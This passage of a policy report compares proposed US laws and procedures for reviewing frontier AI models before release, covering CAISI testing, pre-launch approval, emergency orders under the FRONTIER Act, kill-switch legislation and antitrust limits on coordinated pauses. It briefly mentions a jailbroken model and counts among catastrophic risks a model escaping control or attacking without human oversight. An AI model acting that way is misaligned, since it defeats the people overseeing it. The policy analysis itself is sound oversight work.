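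If China's Ministry of Commerce blocked foreign access to the best Chinese models, foreign criminals would have to wait longer for a capable model they could download, so an American delay would give defenders more time. Companies in Europe and elsewhere would also lose the fallback that many considered after the withdrawal of Fable 5. They would then depend on two governments, each of which could cut off its country's best models without consulting them.

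## Proposed laws and procedures for timing releases

No US statute sets out how officials should review a frontier model before release, or when they may block the release. The current review is based on a voluntary executive order and an unpublished framework. Lawmakers, companies and research groups have proposed alternatives. The easiest way to compare them is to follow one model through each. Suppose an American company has finished a closed model that is better at hacking than anything on sale, and wants to release it next month.

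### Five routes to release

In May 2026, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier proposed voluntary notice, under which a company would show its model to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a few weeks before launch but would still choose the release date. Loesel (2026) endorsed the proposal in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory testing by CAISI. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The company would publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

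*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that models should need approval before launch. A model that failed its review could not go on sale.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes allowing a company to release its model when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a stated legal power.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, has no waiting period. A company would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the day of release, and the Commerce Secretary could stop the model with an emergency order.

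| | Voluntary notice | Compulsory test | Approval before launch | Default to release | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Materially new abilities | Among the most capable models | Training volume and abilities | Published types of ability | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Length of review | A few weeks | Deadline set by statute | – | Fixed maximum | No review period; orders last 45 or 90 days |
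| Early recipients | CAISI | CAISI and testers the company chooses | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Organisations that meet published criteria | – |
| Who decides | Company | Company | CAISI or a licensed private verifier | Officials, within set limits | Commerce Secretary |
| When time expires | Company may release | Company may release | – | Company may release unless officials invoke a legal power | Order lapses unless renewed |
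| Appeal | – | – | – | To another government authority | Hearing, then federal court |
| Publication | – | Findings and the company's response | As much as practicable | Yearly statistics and notice of any restriction | Company's report and redacted verifier reports |

A dash means the proposal, as its supporters describe it, sets no rule. Voluntary notice and the compulsory test need no appeal, because the company makes the final decision. Approval before launch does need one, but Sexton specifies neither an appeal nor a maximum length for the review. Those details would largely determine whether officials could use the process to delay a release for political reasons.

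### Voluntary notice

An earlier paper, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a form of early notice in which a government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous AI abilities and pass them to people who could prepare defences.

Loesel opposes stronger measures because checkpoints tend to expand in scope, as China's filing requirement did when officials began to withhold approval. An American agency might first ask for safeguards against hacking and later ask why a model's answers conflict with federal policy. American courts would probably resist the second demand, so China's experience is only partial evidence for the United States.

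Voluntary notice adds only one recipient, which limits leaks, and it creates no list of partners for companies to lobby over. It gives officials no formal power to delay a model, although the limited release of GPT-5.6 showed that a request can still put pressure on a company. Its main weakness is that companies can leave at any time. After the November 2026 elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, which gives them a reason to promise less.

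Supporters can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic have let the government test their models since 2024. But cooperation is harder when testers advise a company to wait and a rival is about to launch.

### Competition and antitrust law

An invented example shows how competition can lead two companies to release too early. Companies A and B have equally capable models, and each can release now or wait a month while defenders make repairs. The numbers are the companies' profits after subtracting what later attacks would cost them in lawsuits and lost customers. A's profit comes first.

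| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **A releases** | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by releasing than by waiting. It earns 9 instead of 6 if B waits, and 4 instead of 1 if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and earn 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had waited. The profits also leave out most of the harm to hospitals, banks and other victims, so even two companies that trusted each other might not wait as long as the public would want.

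Real companies don't always behave this way. OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra to its own disadvantage, and companies that expect to compete for years have more reason to cooperate than two that meet only once. But OpenAI predicts in its blueprint that competitive pressure will increase as AI speeds up AI development.

AI companies could agree to delay releases, but antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to keep products off the market restricts supply. Safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on competition itself being harmful. Informal encouragement from officials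 doesn't remove the risk either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court wrote that tacit approval by government employees would not have given the oil companies immunity.

Each company may still decide on its own to delay a release, and companies can share some safety information. Roll Call (2026) reported that a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would renew a law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. That law doesn't cover agreements about release dates. OpenAI asks Congress for legal certainty so that developers can share threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents, but its list doesn't include release dates either. Another route is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies an antitrust defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence.

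*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, already identified antitrust law as an obstacle. Under its scheme, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause and notify its competitors, which would pause related work until adequate safeguards were in place. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, would be easy to game.

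Under a broad antitrust exemption, companies could use safety as an excuse to hold back cheap products or resist new competitors. A waiting period set by law avoids much of this problem because companies would be following a public rule rather than a private agreement.

### Compulsory tests without a veto

Under OpenAI's proposal, tests would become compulsory only after CAISI had enough staff and expertise. If CAISI then missed its deadline for any reason, a developer could release its model without penalty. Federal agencies could not use unevaluated models, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

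*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an evaluator that can't withhold permission works more like a government red team than a gate. Publishing a bad result would embarrass the company, and injured people might sue it later. Khan considers this workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, which a lawsuit can't undo.

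Automatic release also matters most when CAISI is busiest. In the week of Astra's launch, four companies announced new or updated models. If CAISI could test only two at a time, the other two might have shipped untested. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and calls for at least $100 million. Khan suggests a single time-limited extension instead of automatic release.

OpenAI's supporters can answer that officials can't delay a model by working slowly if it will be released anyway. Khan accepts that there is value in not having a government censor between a company and its customers. The design therefore protects well against political delay, but it also lets a company ignore a serious warning.

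Its protection against capture is weaker, because CAISI would develop some of its methods with the companies it tests, and those companies would then help decide what counts as dangerous. Khan agrees that the government needs the companies' expertise, but wants CAISI to keep the final say over the content of its methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them.

### Approval before launch

Sexton offers two ways to run a compulsory review. CAISI could decide which models are safe to release, or the government could license private verifiers to do it. CAISI can get classified information more easily, but agencies can be slow, and a White House could interfere with CAISI's decisions. Private verifiers would be more independent of the White House, but developers would pay the verifiers that assess them, which might make the verifiers lenient.

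Loesel's warning about growing checkpoints applies most strongly to this design. Sexton replies that the White House already has a standing veto through export controls and personal relationships, and that a legal process would be more predictable. That is a good argument for replacing the present system, but a law that added a review without changing export controls would give officials two ways to stop a model.

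Approval could also protect large companies from competition. Khan compares the costs of tests and audits to a toll on any start-up that reaches the frontier. Sexton says the rules must not be so onerous that they deter responsible competitors. He wants Congress to fund CAISI, whose reviews might then cost a start-up less than reviews by private verifiers, which developers would pay for.

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit powerful models to the Energy Department before release, with steep daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which Khan likens to aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

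### Why licensing needs an act of Congress

An executive order can direct agencies to use powers they already have, but De Mooy points out that it can't create new compulsory rules, penalties or licences. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of great economic and political significance. Requiring a licence for every frontier model would probably be such a decision.

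The government could cite two existing statutes as authority to delay a release. Export control law lets it require licences, but only for transfers to foreign countries or foreign nationals, so a company that could check its users' nationality could keep serving Americans. The Defense Production Act gives the president broad powers over industry, but nobody has tested in court whether it lets officials forbid the release of a model.

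The legal case for a general licensing power without a new statute is therefore weak. Even with a statute, courts might require the prompt decisions and judicial review that the Supreme Court demanded of film censors in *Freedman*.

### Default to release

De Mooy proposes that officials choose one of five options: approve the release, approve it with conditions, limit it to some users, delay it for a fixed time to gather evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. They would have to give a written reason for each decision. Officials would publish the kinds of capabilities that trigger a review, much as export rules have long included public technical limits for encryption and computers, but could keep the tests classified.

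Under this procedure, officials must act and explain themselves to stop a release, which is a strong defence against political delay. The procedure also limits how long a small group has exclusive access, leaving less time for leaks. The option to delay for more evidence may be a loophole, because officials could use it repeatedly unless the law capped the total delay.

Khan's objection to OpenAI's deadline also applies to a default to release, because an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through. De Mooy's supporters can reply that officials would still have a legal power to stop it, but the main power they have now is export controls, and that use of them is disputed. The default would work better alongside a statute that defined when officials may intervene.

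De Mooy also proposes consequences for officials who fail to report on their reviews. They would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and after repeated failures, the review power would end unless Congress renewed it.

### Emergency orders and the bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving help with weapons that isn't otherwise publicly available, committing a serious attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

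A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would state its reasons and the conditions for ending it. The company could get a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court.

These terms would have made the order against Fable 5 harder to defend, because Anthropic found that other available models could do what the jailbroken model had done. But the Secretary could skip advance notice if the danger was urgent, and the two orders together could last 135 days, compared with the roughly 19 days that Fable 5 was offline.

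The bill would make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, might still use export controls. The Center for American Progress proposes requiring disclosure and court review whichever power officials use. It also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. An override would normally need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so it would be a weak check on a president who supported the restriction.

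The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. They would have up to a year to do so after officials licensed the first verifier. Verifiers would have to report at least every six months, and alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The reports need not coincide with releases, so developers could release a new model between them. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits, which removes one reason for them to be strict. However, officials could order a repeat assessment, and Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent.

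The AI Kill Switch Act mainly concerns models already in use. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A company that defied the order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would reserve much of this power for Commerce, so the two bills would conflict if Congress passed both unchanged.

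Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft in June 2026. It includes reporting duties, private verifiers and a three-year limit on some state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal tests are ready, neither will be in effect for a time.

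Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, on 23 July, the same day as the Kill Switch Act. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees. In June, a House committee approved another Obernolte bill, which would give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

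Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to hold more hearings and propose more AI laws. Any bill will still need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump rejected a stricter draft of the June order.

### Independent assessors and early recipients

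The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the voluntary order but adding outside assessors. The NSA director now helps to set the classified standard and also decides which models meet it. Federally funded research centres, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would provide a second opinion. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money and already have secure facilities and technical staff.

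The centres depend on government contracts, so they would be better at resisting pressure from companies than from an administration. Using them would also add time, cost and another place from which a model might leak. The Federation argues that the cost is manageable because the centres already do this kind of work for the same agencies.

It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rejected power company could then check whether it met the criteria, even if the partners' names stayed secret. Published criteria would help Sexton's plan most, because giving infrastructure defenders early access creates many opportunities for leaks and favouritism. A supporter of the plan could reply that these defenders need time to make repairs.

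### How the designs handle open-weight models

If the company plans to publish the model's weights, voluntary notice might give defenders a few weeks to prepare, but the company could still publish after a bad test result. It could also do so under OpenAI's compulsory test. Khan adds that a developer can't report incidents involving copies it can't observe.

Letting a company release its model if officials miss the deadline is also riskier for open-weight models, because officials could not undo the release. De Mooy proposes that reviewers consider how a company plans to release a model, including whether it will publish the weights. A law could go further and allow one longer extension for open-weight models whose tests are unfinished.

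Required approval before launch and a FRONTIER Act order could both stop an American company before it releases a model. Supporters of open models can reply that blocking a release would deprive researchers and small firms of useful software while foreign developers published similar models. This argument is strong if people can already download an equally capable model, but weak if the American model is far ahead.

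The Kill Switch Act would probably do little about open-weight models. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A model that a company gives away may never earn that much. If one did, the company could shut down its own service but not the copies others had downloaded.
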